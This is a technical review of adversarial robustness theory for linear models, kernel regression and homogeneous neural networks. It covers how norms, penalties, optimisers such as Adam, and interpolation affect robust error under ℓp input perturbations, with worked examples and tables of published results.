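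All three norms agree at ε = 0.3, and some such agreement is unavoidable at large radii. The constraints require every clean score to exceed ε‖w‖∗, so any feasible w has a margin between ε and γ in the attack norm. As ε approaches γ, only directions close to the one that attains γ remain feasible. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which every separator of the attacked data is optimal for every norm.

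### Diagonal linear networks

The parameterisation can also change the norm. A diagonal linear network is a linear classifier whose weights are differences of squares,

wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ²,

and gradient descent acts on a and b instead of w. The network can represent every linear classifier, so it is no more expressive than w itself. But the cheapest way to produce a given wⱼ is to set either aⱼ or bⱼ to zero, which makes the sum of their squares |wⱼ|. The smallest squared Euclidean length of the parameters is therefore ‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 penalty on a and b is exactly an ℓ1 penalty on w, for every λ.

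The effect on unpenalised training shows up in the speed of each weight. With infinitely small steps, wⱼ changes at the rate

4(aⱼ² + bⱼ²) × (−∂L/∂wⱼ).

Weights whose parameters are already large change faster. If all parameters start small, the few weights with the most consistent gradients become much larger in magnitude than the rest, and the solution tends to be sparse.

The proof that this leads to the ℓ1 solution is incomplete. Tsilivis and colleagues apply a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu, which guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions. The problem is not convex in a and b, so such a point may not be optimal. For example, on the two-point data with ε = 0.1, if the parameters of the first weight start at exactly zero, their gradient is also zero and they never move. Training then ends along (0, 1) with an ℓ1 norm of 6.67, while the minimum is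 2.5, along (1, 0). Starting every parameter at the same small positive value avoids this, as Tsilivis and colleagues do in their simulations. They believe that a proof of global optimality is within reach.

### The attack's extra term in the error bound

A classical way to compare norms uses Rademacher complexity, which is the average, over random ±1 labels, of the best correlation that any classifier in a class achieves with those labels on the training inputs. A class that can match random labels well can also fit noise. With 95% confidence, every classifier in the class satisfies

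robust error ≤ robust training loss + 2 × complexity + 4.1/√n,

where the complexity uses attacked scores. The training loss here is 1 for scores below zero, 0 for scores above 1, and a straight line in between, so it vanishes for a robust SVM.

The attack subtracts the same ε‖w‖∗ from every score. Multiplied by n random signs and averaged, this becomes ε‖w‖∗ times a random number of size about 1/√n. The class can exploit that number only when it is negative, which happens half the time. The attack therefore adds at most

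(ε / 2√n) × the largest ‖w‖∗ in the class

to the clean complexity. Under an ℓ∞ attack, this largest value is W among vectors with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, but W√d among vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. The ℓ2 class therefore has an attack term that grows with the dimension.

Earlier authors concluded from this that the dual norm is the right penalty. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the radius W also matters, because the class must be large enough to contain the true weights w⋆. They compare the bounds for ℓ∞ attacks when w⋆ and the inputs are either dense or k-sparse (about k non-zero entries). The table leaves out constants and a common factor of 1/√n, and takes the non-zero entries to be of order 1.

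| True weights | Inputs | Bound with ℓ1 | Bound with ℓ2 | Better penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | ℓ2 slightly at ε = 0, then similar |
| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 |
| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ2 |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) | similar at ε = 0, then ℓ1 |

With 512 dimensions and k = 4, the attack term in the last row is 4ε for the ℓ1 penalty and 45ε for the ℓ2 penalty. The third row shows that the dual norm is not always best.

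These bounds are useful for ranking penalties but not for predicting errors. With dense inputs and dense weights, they exceed 100% unless n is well above d², which is far outside the over-parameterised range. The proof also requires w⋆ to give every attacked input a score of at least 1, although the paper's stated condition is only correct classification. Rescaling w⋆ multiplies both bounds by the same factor, so the ranking of the penalties does not change.

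### Simulations with three training methods

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the ranking in 512 dimensions, with labels given by the sign of w⋆·x and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They trained with coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. For each dataset they estimated γ for ℓ∞ attacks, then set the attack size to a fraction of γ for both training and testing. Nearly all runs classified every attacked training example correctly, so the reported gap between training and test accuracy is the robust error.

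With dense inputs and dense true weights, the three methods had similar errors after clean training. But at ε = γ/4 and with few examples, the robust error of gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the other two. The bound predicted roughly equal performance, so it underestimates the benefit of the ℓ1 norm here.

When only about 4 of the 512 true weights were non-zero, coordinate descent and the diagonal network outperformed gradient descent even without an attack, and the attack widened the gap. When the true weights were dense and the inputs sparse, gradient descent could still perform better under attack, as the bound suggests.

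Coordinate descent's advantage generally grew as ε rose from zero to γ/4, then shrank at larger radii, since all the norms must agree as ε approaches γ. Lower robust error did not always bring lower standard error. With dense inputs and weights and ε = γ/2, coordinate descent had lower robust error than gradient descent but higher standard error.

Training in these experiments stopped at a loss of 0.001 or after 200,000 steps, when the classifiers being compared were still some way from their limits. With 500 examples and a total loss of 0.001, the theory guarantees only a little over half of the largest robust margin. The simulations also use no penalty, so they do not show whether gradient descent with a well-chosen λ would have closed the gap.

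### The best penalty when λ is tuned

Vilucchio and colleagues answer that question for inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The label depends on w⋆·x, and the entries of w⋆ are drawn independently from some distribution. Their theorem, derived with the CGMT, gives the limiting errors as n and d grow in proportion, for ℓp attacks with p > 1 and penalties λ‖w‖ᵣʳ with r ≥ 1.

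If the labels contain no noise, both errors depend on two quantities: the cosine c between w and w⋆, and the attack's effect on a score of standard deviation 1, s = ε‖w‖∗/‖w‖₂. The standard error is arccos(c)/π. The boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip, is

2 ∫₀ˢ φ(v) Φ( cv/√(1 − c²) ) dv,

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable. A solver finds c and s from a system of eight scalar equations.

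Those equations show how the two norms interact. Up to scaling, each trained weight minimises

(w − noisy observation of the true weight)² + A|w|ʳ + B|w|^(p∗),

where A grows with λ, B with the strength of the attack, and p∗ is the order of the dual norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack p∗ is 1, and the last term produces the soft-thresholding described earlier, whatever the explicit penalty. An explicit ℓ1 penalty raises the cut-off further, whereas an ℓ2 penalty shrinks the weights that survive.

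For ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε₀/√d with ε₀ = 0.2, Vilucchio and colleagues compared ℓr penalties with r = 1, 2 and 3, tuning λ separately for each. The ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error when n/d was small. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions matched the predictions. The advantage came from the boundary error, which approached zero as n/d did only for the ℓ1 penalty.

A single training example in 1,000 dimensions shows why. With an ℓ2 penalty, the trained w is the example with each coordinate moved slightly towards zero. With an ℓ1 penalty, all the weight goes to the example's largest coordinate. With only one example to learn from, both classifiers have a standard error near 50%. But ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 25 with the ℓ2 penalty and 1 with the ℓ1 penalty, so the boundary error at this attack radius is about 6.3% for the first and 0.25% for the second.

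The advantage of ℓ1 grows with the attack radius and shrinks as the amount of data increases. Vilucchio and colleagues map the difference in robust error across attack radii and values of n/d, and it ranges from about 4 percentage points in favour of ℓ2 to about 10 in favour of ℓ1. The ℓ2 penalty is as good or better when the attack is weak and n/d is closer to 1.

At n/d = 1, the best order r also falls gradually from 2 towards 1 as the attack radius ε₀ rises from 0.01 to 0.6. At intermediate radii, an order between 1 and 2 works better than either 1 or 2. At n/d = 0.1, the decrease also appears with λ fixed at 0.0001, so it does not depend on careful tuning.

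In the simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues, by contrast, the advantage of ℓ1 eventually shrank as the radius grew, because their classifiers had to fit every attacked example, which leaves little choice of direction when ε is close to γ. A penalised classifier can misclassify some training examples, so the norm still matters at such radii.

Two further checks are less decisive. For attacks in the ℓ3/2 norm, whose dual is ℓ3, the best penalty order r approached 3 as the attack radius grew, but the search stopped at r = 3, so it could not have found a higher optimum. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the ℓ1 penalty did best against ℓ∞ attacks, but all the errors were around 1% or below on 1,000 test images, so the differences amount to only a few images.

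### When some features are easier to attack

An ℓp attack treats every coordinate alike. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study attackers who can move some features further than others. In their model, the inputs consist of blocks of Gaussian features, and each block has its own variance, typical size of true weight, and exposure to the attack. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid. The learner trains with an ℓ2 penalty and may use a differently shaped ellipsoid from the attacker's.

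One paper measures the usefulness of a set of features by the average of y(w⋆·x) over those features, and its robustness by the same average after the worst attack. A set can be useful without being robust. The paper finds that defending against some attack directions raises the standard error, while the learner can defend against others without losing accuracy.

Consider a small example with noiseless labels and two equally large blocks of features with variance 1. The attacker can change only the second block, by a vector of Euclidean length 1. Suppose that w⋆ has length 1, divided equally between the blocks. A learner who defends the second block reduces the weights there.

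| Weights on the second block, relative to w⋆ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0% | 52% |
| halved | 10% | 35% |
| zero | 25% | 25% |

Here each gain in robustness reduces accuracy. If the true weights on the second block are zero, however, any weight that training puts there is noise, and removing it lowers both the standard and the robust error.

Tanner and colleagues find that when there is only one block of features, every form of adversarial training performs the same once data are plentiful, because training cannot shift weight from one block to another. A model with identical features therefore does not capture part of what adversarial training can do. They also find that protecting all features uniformly is an effective defence, which is useful when the learner does not know which features will be attacked.

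Vilucchio and colleagues extend this model to other quadratic penalties. Under the dual-norm rule, the learner then penalises weights most heavily on the features the attacker can move furthest. In an experiment with two equal blocks and 1,000 dimensions, this penalty gave a lower robust error than the plain ℓ2 penalty, and the gap widened as the radius increased.

### Which norm Adam favours

For each weight, the widely used optimiser Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to ±1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. One might therefore expect it to maximise the margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm of w.

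Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *Watch Your Step* that this depends on how the learning rate changes over time. Their results below are for a linear classifier and a learning rate proportional to t^α.

| Learning rate | Norm of w in the margin |
|---|---|
| decaying (−1 < α < 0) | ℓ∞, if the direction of w converges |
| constant, or growing no faster than √t | ℓ∞, if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries |
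| growing faster than √t | a weighted ℓ2 norm that depends on the training run |

This happens because Adam's running average of squared gradients can shrink no faster than a fixed rate. If the learning-rate schedule is fast enough, the gradients shrink faster than that, and the averages for different weights keep the relative sizes set by the early gradients. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a fixed step size for each weight. For linear classifiers this needs a growing learning rate, which is unusual, but in networks with more than two layers a constant rate is enough.

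The theorems do not cover adversarial training, since the loss contains only unperturbed inputs, but two of them seem to extend to linear classifiers under attack. These two apply to any model whose output scales with a power of its parameters and satisfies mild smoothness conditions. The attacked score w·(yx) − ε‖w‖∗ meets these conditions if we treat yx as the input and +1 as the label. The theorem for decaying rates, the most common schedule, also requires the model to be continuously differentiable. It therefore does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks, the most common kind, because the attacked score then contains the ℓ1 norm, which is not differentiable everywhere.

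The stability constant and the batch size can also change the norm in which Adam maximises the margin. Implementations add this small constant to the denominator of Adam's update, but Gronich and Vardi set it to zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that with any fixed positive constant, Adam eventually reaches the ordinary ℓ2 margin, because the constant outweighs the vanishing gradients. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, construct clean datasets on which Adam also reaches the ℓ2 margin when it uses one example per step. Signum (sign descent with momentum) reaches the ℓ∞ margin at every batch size.

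Sign descent maximises the margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which suits ℓ1 attacks rather than ℓ∞ attacks because the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is ℓ1. If the gradient has no zero entries in the limit, sign descent gives every weight the same absolute value. Then ‖w‖₁ = √d‖w‖₂, the largest value possible for a given ‖w‖₂, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by the largest amount possible for that ‖w‖₂.

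### Choosing for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks

Against ℓ2 attacks, the Euclidean penalty and plain gradient descent are the natural choice. With this penalty, the attack term in the error bound does not depend on the dimension. In the exact calculations of Vilucchio and colleagues at n/d = 0.1, the best penalty order stayed near 2 or moved towards it as the attack radius grew. Only the data could give a reason to prefer ℓ1. If only k of d weights matter and the inputs are dense, the clean part of the bound is k√(log d) for ℓ1 and √(kd) for ℓ2, with or without an attack. This argument for ℓ1 rests on the bound alone, since the simulations with sparse weights used ℓ∞ attacks.

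Against ℓ∞ attacks, the evidence for the ℓ1 penalty is strongest when few of the true weights matter, a case where the bounds and simulations agree. The evidence is also good when examples are scarce and the attack is strong, even if the true weights are dense. The ℓ2 penalty is the better starting point for sparse inputs with many relevant weights, or for a weak attack with plenty of data. Since the best penalty order r can lie between 1 and 2, it is worth fitting a path of λ values for r = 1, 1.5 and 2 and comparing the robust errors on held-out data.

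For linear classifiers, an explicit penalty sets the norm more dependably than the optimiser does. Tsilivis and colleagues had difficulty running coordinate descent at large radii, while a convex solver handles the ℓ1 penalty directly. With a positive λ, the training problem is convex and has a finite solution, so gradient descent, Adam and coordinate descent should all reach the same minimum, and the optimiser's own norm should affect the result only if training stops early.

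## Regression with squared loss

When the target y is a number instead of a label, a model cannot lower its loss just by making its scores larger. Adversarial training with squared loss therefore has a finite solution at every positive attack radius ε, even with no penalty on the weights. In an over-parameterised model with small ε, this solution is an interpolator: it fits every clean training target exactly. It has the smallest dual norm of all interpolators and is the regression counterpart of the robust SVM.

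### The worst-case squared loss

The clean loss on one example is (y − w·x)². A perturbation δ changes the residual y − w·x by −w·δ, which can be any number between −ε‖w‖∗ and ε‖w‖∗. The square is largest when the change pushes the residual further from zero, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)².

The loss can be zero only if w = 0 and y = 0. It is at least ε²‖w‖∗², which grows without bound as w gets longer, so some finite w attains the minimum. Only one scale of w fits the targets, and any extra length increases the error the attacker can cause.

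The adversarial loss expands to r² + 2ε‖w‖∗|r| + ε²‖w‖∗², where r is the residual. The middle term has a kink at r = 0, which can make an exact fit optimal.

### The interpolator of smallest dual norm

If the n training inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution. Any interpolator w has average attacked loss ε²‖w‖∗², so the best interpolator, ŵ, is the one with the smallest dual norm, N. A model with nonzero residuals could still have a lower loss than ŵ if its dual norm were much smaller.

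Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, find exactly when this happens. By duality, N is also the largest value of Σαᵢyᵢ over all α for which Σαᵢxᵢ has attack norm at most 1. Let α̂ attain this maximum. Then ŵ minimises the adversarial loss if and only if ε is at most

ε̄ = 1 / (n maxᵢ |α̂ᵢ|).

If several α attain the maximum, the one with the smallest maxᵢ |αᵢ| gives the threshold.

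The number α̂ᵢ is the rate at which N changes with the target yᵢ. Leaving a small residual r on example i adds r to the error on that example and lowers the dual norm by |α̂ᵢ|r, which reduces the error on each of the n examples by ε|α̂ᵢ|r. The exact fit therefore remains optimal as long as nε|α̂ᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove the theorem by checking when zero is a subgradient of the loss at ŵ. There is also a direct proof that ŵ is optimal below the threshold. Take any w with residuals rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average of |rᵢ|. Since Σα̂ᵢxᵢ has attack norm at most 1,

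‖w‖∗ ≥ Σα̂ᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σα̂ᵢ(yᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ N − r̄/ε̄.

An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the average attacked loss is at least

(r̄ + ε‖w‖∗)² ≥ (εN + (1 − ε/ε̄) r̄)²,

where the last step assumes ε ≤ ε̄. The right side is then at least ε²N², the loss of ŵ.

In linear regression, adversarial training below ε̄ produces a model that fits the clean data perfectly. Donhauser and colleagues write that adversarial training prevents interpolation, which is true of the attacked data, since no w can fit them.

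### Above the threshold

With a single example (x, y), where y > 0, the change at the threshold is as abrupt as it can be. To make the prediction w·x equal to p, the learner needs a dual norm of at least |p|/‖x‖. For p between 0 and y, the square root of the loss is then

y − p + εp/‖x‖,

a straight line in p. If ε < ‖x‖ the line slopes down and the best prediction is p = y. If ε > ‖x‖ it slopes up and the best prediction is 0. At ε = ‖x‖ every p in between is equally good. The theorem gives the same threshold, since α̂ = 1/‖x‖.

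With more examples, there is usually a range of radii for which the solution is neither the exact fit nor zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that w = 0 is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|, where ‖·‖ is the attack norm. For targets of ±1, this threshold is ‖x̄‖, the same radius at which the logistic classifier becomes zero.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 3 and 4, under an ℓ2 attack. The only interpolator is (3, 4), which has length 5, and α̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The fit stays exact up to ε̄ = 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and the weights reach zero at 5/7 ≈ 0.714.

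| Attack radius ε | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | (3, 4) |
| 0.65 | (3, 3.84) |
| 0.70 | (3, 3.53) |
| 0.71 | (1.8, 2.2) |
| 0.714 or more | (0, 0) |

The model first loses its exact fit on the larger target, which requires the most norm to fit. It fits the other example exactly until shortly before the weights collapse.

For n orthogonal inputs of equal length ℓ under ℓ2 attacks, the exact fit ends at attack radius ℓ‖y‖₂/(n max|yᵢ|), and the weights reach zero at ℓ‖y‖₂/(n mean|yᵢ|). The first radius is at most ℓ/√n, so with 10,000 such inputs, an attack of 1% of the input length is enough to end the exact fit.

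### What ε does here and λ does in classification

In classification, the penalised logistic solution reaches the direction of the robust SVM only as λ tends to zero. In regression, the attack itself acts as a penalty, and the solution is the same ŵ for every positive training radius ε up to ε̄.

Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the clean squared loss, reaches its interpolator only in the limit λ → 0. Ribeiro and colleagues compare it with adversarial training on simulated data with 60 examples and 200 features. The training error of ridge regression falls gradually as λ shrinks, while that of adversarial training drops suddenly at ε̄. Like the adversarial loss, the hinge loss in classification has a kink, so it also reaches its limit early.

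In regression, the attack also determines which norm the solution minimises. For ℓ∞ attacks below the threshold, the solution is always an interpolator of smallest ℓ1 norm, regardless of the optimiser. The robust SVM for ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, can change with ε and with the norm in the penalty or optimiser.

Another difference is that ε needs no adjustment for the scale of the targets. Multiplying every target by 10 multiplies the trained weights by 10 and leaves ε̄ unchanged. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the clean loss, and its usual error guarantee requires λ to be proportional to the noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training with a radius of order √(log d / n), whatever the noise level. For large n this radius exceeds ε̄, so the guarantee applies to a model that does not interpolate.

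### The interpolator can be worse than predicting zero

Because ε has no effect below ε̄, training against a weak attack may give no protection beyond that of the ordinary interpolator. Donhauser and colleagues calculate how robust the ℓ2 interpolator is when the inputs are standard normal and the targets are exactly w⋆·x, with ‖w⋆‖₂ = 1. They test it with consistent ℓ2 attacks, which do not change w⋆·x. If R is the standard squared error and O is the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to w⋆, then

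robust squared error = R + ε²O + ε√(8RO/π).

With four dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, the limiting values are as follows.

| Model | Standard squared error | Robust squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolator of smallest ℓ2 norm | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression with the best λ | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |

With 1,000 examples, the threshold ε̄ in this model is about 0.5. The test radius of 0.4 is below this threshold, so adversarial training at that radius would return the interpolator in the first row, which is less robust than a predictor that ignores the input. The labels contain no noise, so noise cannot explain the interpolator's poor robustness. Ridge regression shrinks the perpendicular part of w faster than the useful part, and only the perpendicular part is exposed to the attack.

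### Kernel regression and the ratio of λ to ε²

Kernel regression extends the linear model to curved functions. It maps each input x to a long, possibly infinite list of features φ(x) and fits a function f that is linear in those features. The norm ‖f‖ of its weights measures how complicated f is.

The attack can be extended by perturbing the features directly. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the worst-case loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)². The threshold argument still holds unchanged if the features of the training inputs are linearly independent. On a dataset of abalone measurements, this kind of training also protected against attacks on the inputs. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, a model trained with feature radius 0.1 still explained 30% of the variance in the targets, whereas cross-validated kernel ridge regression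 did worse than predicting the mean. However, this training reduced the variance explained on clean data from 57% to 38%.

If the attacker perturbs the input itself, the worst-case loss has no closed form. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, study small ℓ2 attacks with a penalty λ‖f‖², and let ε and λ go to zero together on a fixed training set. For small δ, f(x + δ) is close to f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, so the loss on one example is approximately

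(|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂)².

The kink again forces an exact fit if λ is much smaller than ε. What remains is to choose among interpolating functions the one that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂² + (λ/ε²)‖f‖².

The limit therefore depends on how fast λ shrinks relative to ε².

| Size of λ | What the solution approaches |
|---|---|
| much larger than ε², much smaller than ε | the interpolator of smallest norm, f̂₀ |
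| of order ε² | a compromise between the other two |
| much smaller than ε², much larger than ε^2.5 | an interpolator that is flat at every training point |

All three cases follow from one formula,

f̂₀ − (PΣP + (λ/ε²)I)⁻¹ PΣf̂₀.

Here Σ is the operator for which ⟨f, Σf⟩ is the average squared gradient of f at the training points, and P projects onto functions that are zero at all of those points. The paper's main text prints a plus sign before the correction, but its proof gives a minus. The distance from the true solution is at most a constant times ε^2.5/λ + λ.

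Flatness at the training points does not guarantee robustness, because it forces the function to be steeper elsewhere. Suppose f must equal −1 at t = −1 and 1 at t = 1. A straight line has slope 1 throughout, while the lowest-degree polynomial that is also flat at both points, (3t − t³)/2, has slope 1.5 at t = 0. Zhang and Li prove that for two nearby points and a linear true function, a suitable λ of order ε² gives both the lowest error and the smallest maximum slope. A much larger λ does about as well as f̂₀, and a much smaller one does worse.

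In linear regression with an ℓ2 attack, the correction vanishes. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so it cannot be flat at the training points and steep between them.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Zhang and Li ran adversarial training without a penalty on simulated data in three dimensions. The test error was lowest after 1,000 steps, at 0.136, and rose to 0.151 after 30,000. On pairs of MNIST digits, they replaced the attack with random noise, for which they prove a similar formula. Even a tiny λ gave a lower error than training without noise (0.16 against 0.21 for 2s and 7s), which the theory does not predict.

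### More parameters can raise the robust error

In a linear model the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so one cannot change the first without changing the second. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate them with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. It predicts

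f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ σ(vⱼ·x),

with N random unit vectors vⱼ and trained weights θⱼ. The function σ is a ReLU, max(0, t), shifted to have mean zero. The inputs are standard normal, and the target is linear in x with coefficients of length 1, plus noise of variance τ². Training uses the squared loss under an ℓ2 attack and no penalty.

They derive the limiting robust error as N, n and d grow in proportion. They first show that few units are close enough to their kink for the attack to switch them on or off. The rest are linear within the attack radius, so the worst-case loss is again close to (|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖₂)². The length of the gradient is nearly the same for almost every input, so they replace it with a single norm of θ. They then swap the nonlinear part of each feature for independent Gaussian noise and apply the CGMT. This gives an optimisation over five scalars, whose predictions agree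 well with gradient descent on 300 examples in 100 dimensions.

Without an attack, these models show double descent, and the error is lowest when N/n is infinite. Under attack, with three examples per dimension and no noise, the best N/n is finite but still above 1 for radii up to 0.5, and adding parameters beyond that point raises the robust error. With 100 examples per dimension, even a weak attack of radius 0.1 can make the robust error rise with every added parameter, starting from the smallest models.

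For radii of 1 or more, the robust error rises to a peak at some N/n above 1 and then falls. It never drops below 1 + τ², the error of always predicting zero. An attack of this radius is strong because it can shift the linear part of the target by one standard deviation.

This appears to conflict with a known result, cited by Hassani and Javanmard, that a model needs many parameters to interpolate data smoothly. They reply that a robust model may not need to interpolate at all. A small model's output can change slowly with its input even if the model doesn't fit the training targets exactly.

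### The cost of interpolating noisy targets

The results so far concern particular interpolators. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that no interpolator is robust when the data are noisy and the dimension is fixed. The theorem covers every method that fits each training target to within a tolerance κ, whatever its architecture or training procedure.

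They assume that

- the inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d, with a density between two positive constants
- each target is f⋆(x) plus independent Gaussian noise ξ of variance σ²
- f⋆ is bounded and has smoothness β, where β = 1 means that its slope is bounded and larger values mean more bounded derivatives.

The quantity of interest is the lowest robust squared error that any such method can guarantee for all these f⋆. Up to constant factors, it equals

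ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + E[ max over i with ‖xᵢ − x‖ ≤ ε of (|ξᵢ| − κ)₊² ],

where x is a fresh input and the maximum is zero if no training input is within reach. The first two terms are the best possible rate without the requirement to interpolate. The third is the cost of interpolation. An attacker can move x onto the nearby training input with the most noise, where the model has to reproduce that noise.

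Up to a constant, nε^d training inputs lie within distance ε. If κ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the loss is as follows.

| Training inputs within reach | Cost of interpolation |
|---|---|
| nε^d tends to 0 | of order nε^d |
| nε^d stays above a positive constant | does not tend to 0 |
| nε^d exceeds a multiple of log n | of order log(nε^d) |

Take 10,000 uniform inputs on the interval from 0 to 1, with β = 1 and ε = 0.01. The first two terms are 0.0001 and about 0.002. About 200 training inputs are within reach of a typical x, and the largest squared noise among 200 examples averages about 9σ². At a fixed radius, more data makes this worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A tolerance that is a large enough multiple of √(log n) avoids the problem at every radius, but the model then no longer fits the noise.

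Without an attack, some interpolators reach the best possible rate. Peng and Yang show the contrast in simulations that fit 80 noisy samples of x³ − x between −2 and 2, with noise variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each target | 0.07 | 0.49 |
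| Local polynomial that interpolates | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Two-layer network of smallest norm that interpolates | 0.82 | 2.64 |

Peng and Yang conclude that networks trained to near-zero error cannot be optimally robust. This follows from their assumptions, but two of them limit how far it applies to image classifiers. The first is that the targets contain noise, since the third term vanishes without it. The second is that the dimension is small enough for the attack to reach a training input. With 50,000 examples and a radius of 8/255, nε^d is above 1 only for d up to 3, while a small colour image has thousands of dimensions. The result could still matter for images if they lie close to a surface of very low dimension, but the theorem does not cover that case.

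*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of a very wide network. The model is trained on clean data by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training stops early, at the right time, the robust error reaches the best possible rate, provided the true function is smooth enough. If training continues to interpolation, the robust error is at least of order log(nε^d) whenever nε^d grows without bound. In the paper's experiments, the robust error first fell and then rose with training time on all three datasets. It rose sharply in one dimension, but levelled off in five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten variables.

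## Neural networks

In many neural networks, adversarial training still makes the weights grow without bound, and any direction they converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest robust margin. Only the robust SVM satisfies those conditions for a linear classifier, but several directions can for a network, including some with a small margin. The starting weights help determine which one training reaches.

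### What scaling preserves

A network with parameter vector θ and output f(x; θ) is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying θ by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. A linear classifier has degree 1. A network with L layers, ReLU activations and no biases has degree L, since every layer contributes one factor of c. The network remains homogeneous if the first layer has biases, but biases in later layers break the property, as do the skip connections of residual networks.

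The attacked score of a training example is now

qᵢ(θ) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ; θ).

The dual-norm formula no longer applies, because f is not linear in x. But multiplying θ by c still multiplies the attacked score by c^L. So if some θ makes every attacked score positive, scaling up that θ drives the logistic or exponential loss towards zero, and the loss again has no minimiser.

Most of the vanishing-penalty theorem survives too. Let θ_λ be a global minimiser of the exponential loss plus λ‖θ‖₂², and let R be its length. Let M be the largest value that the smallest attacked score can take when θ has length 1. The comparison at equal length uses only scaling, so it gives

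minᵢ qᵢ(θ_λ) / R^L ≥ M − log(n)/R^L.

The margin of the global minimiser therefore tends to the largest possible margin as λ tends to zero. The minimiser's direction may not converge, because the last step of the linear proof requires concave scores and several directions can now share the largest margin. More seriously, the objective is no longer convex, so gradient methods may never find the global minimiser.

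### KKT points

The margin problem for a homogeneous network is

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point satisfies the constraints and has the form θ = Σᵢ αᵢ∇qᵢ(θ), where each αᵢ is non-negative and is zero if qᵢ(θ) exceeds 1. Where qᵢ has a kink, a subgradient replaces the gradient. The robust SVM satisfies conditions of the same form, which are sufficient for optimality in that problem. For a network they are only necessary, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

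For clean training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves that any limit of θ/‖θ‖₂ has the same direction as a KKT point of this problem with ε = 0. The theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also covers gradient descent itself under further assumptions. The result applies once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss.

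A network with two weights shows how far a KKT point can be from the best solution. Let f(x) = a³x₁ + b³x₂, which has degree 3, be trained on the single example x = (2, 1) with label +1. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, 1/a falls exactly twice as fast as 1/b. If 1/a reaches zero first, a grows without bound while b stays finite. If 1/b reaches zero first, b grows without bound while a stays finite.

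| Start (both weights positive) | Limit direction of (a, b) | Margin in parameter space | Distance from x to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| b below 2a | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| b exactly 2a | (0.447, 0.894) | 0.894 | 1.24 |
| b above 2a | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three directions are KKT points. The third is a local optimum, so a region of starting weights leads to it, although its margin is only half the largest margin.

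The rows also rank differently in the last two columns. The middle row has the smallest margin in parameter space, but its decision boundary is further from the example than the bottom row's is. None of the three reaches the largest possible distance, √5 ≈ 2.24, which the ordinary SVM attains. Maximising the margin in parameter space keeps θ short, which does not necessarily keep the decision boundary far from the data.

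### Adversarial training of homogeneous networks

Adversarial training directly constrains the distance from each training example to the decision boundary in input space. If the loss goes to zero against an exact attack, the network correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example. Each example then lies more than ε from the boundary, even if θ has reached a poor KKT point.

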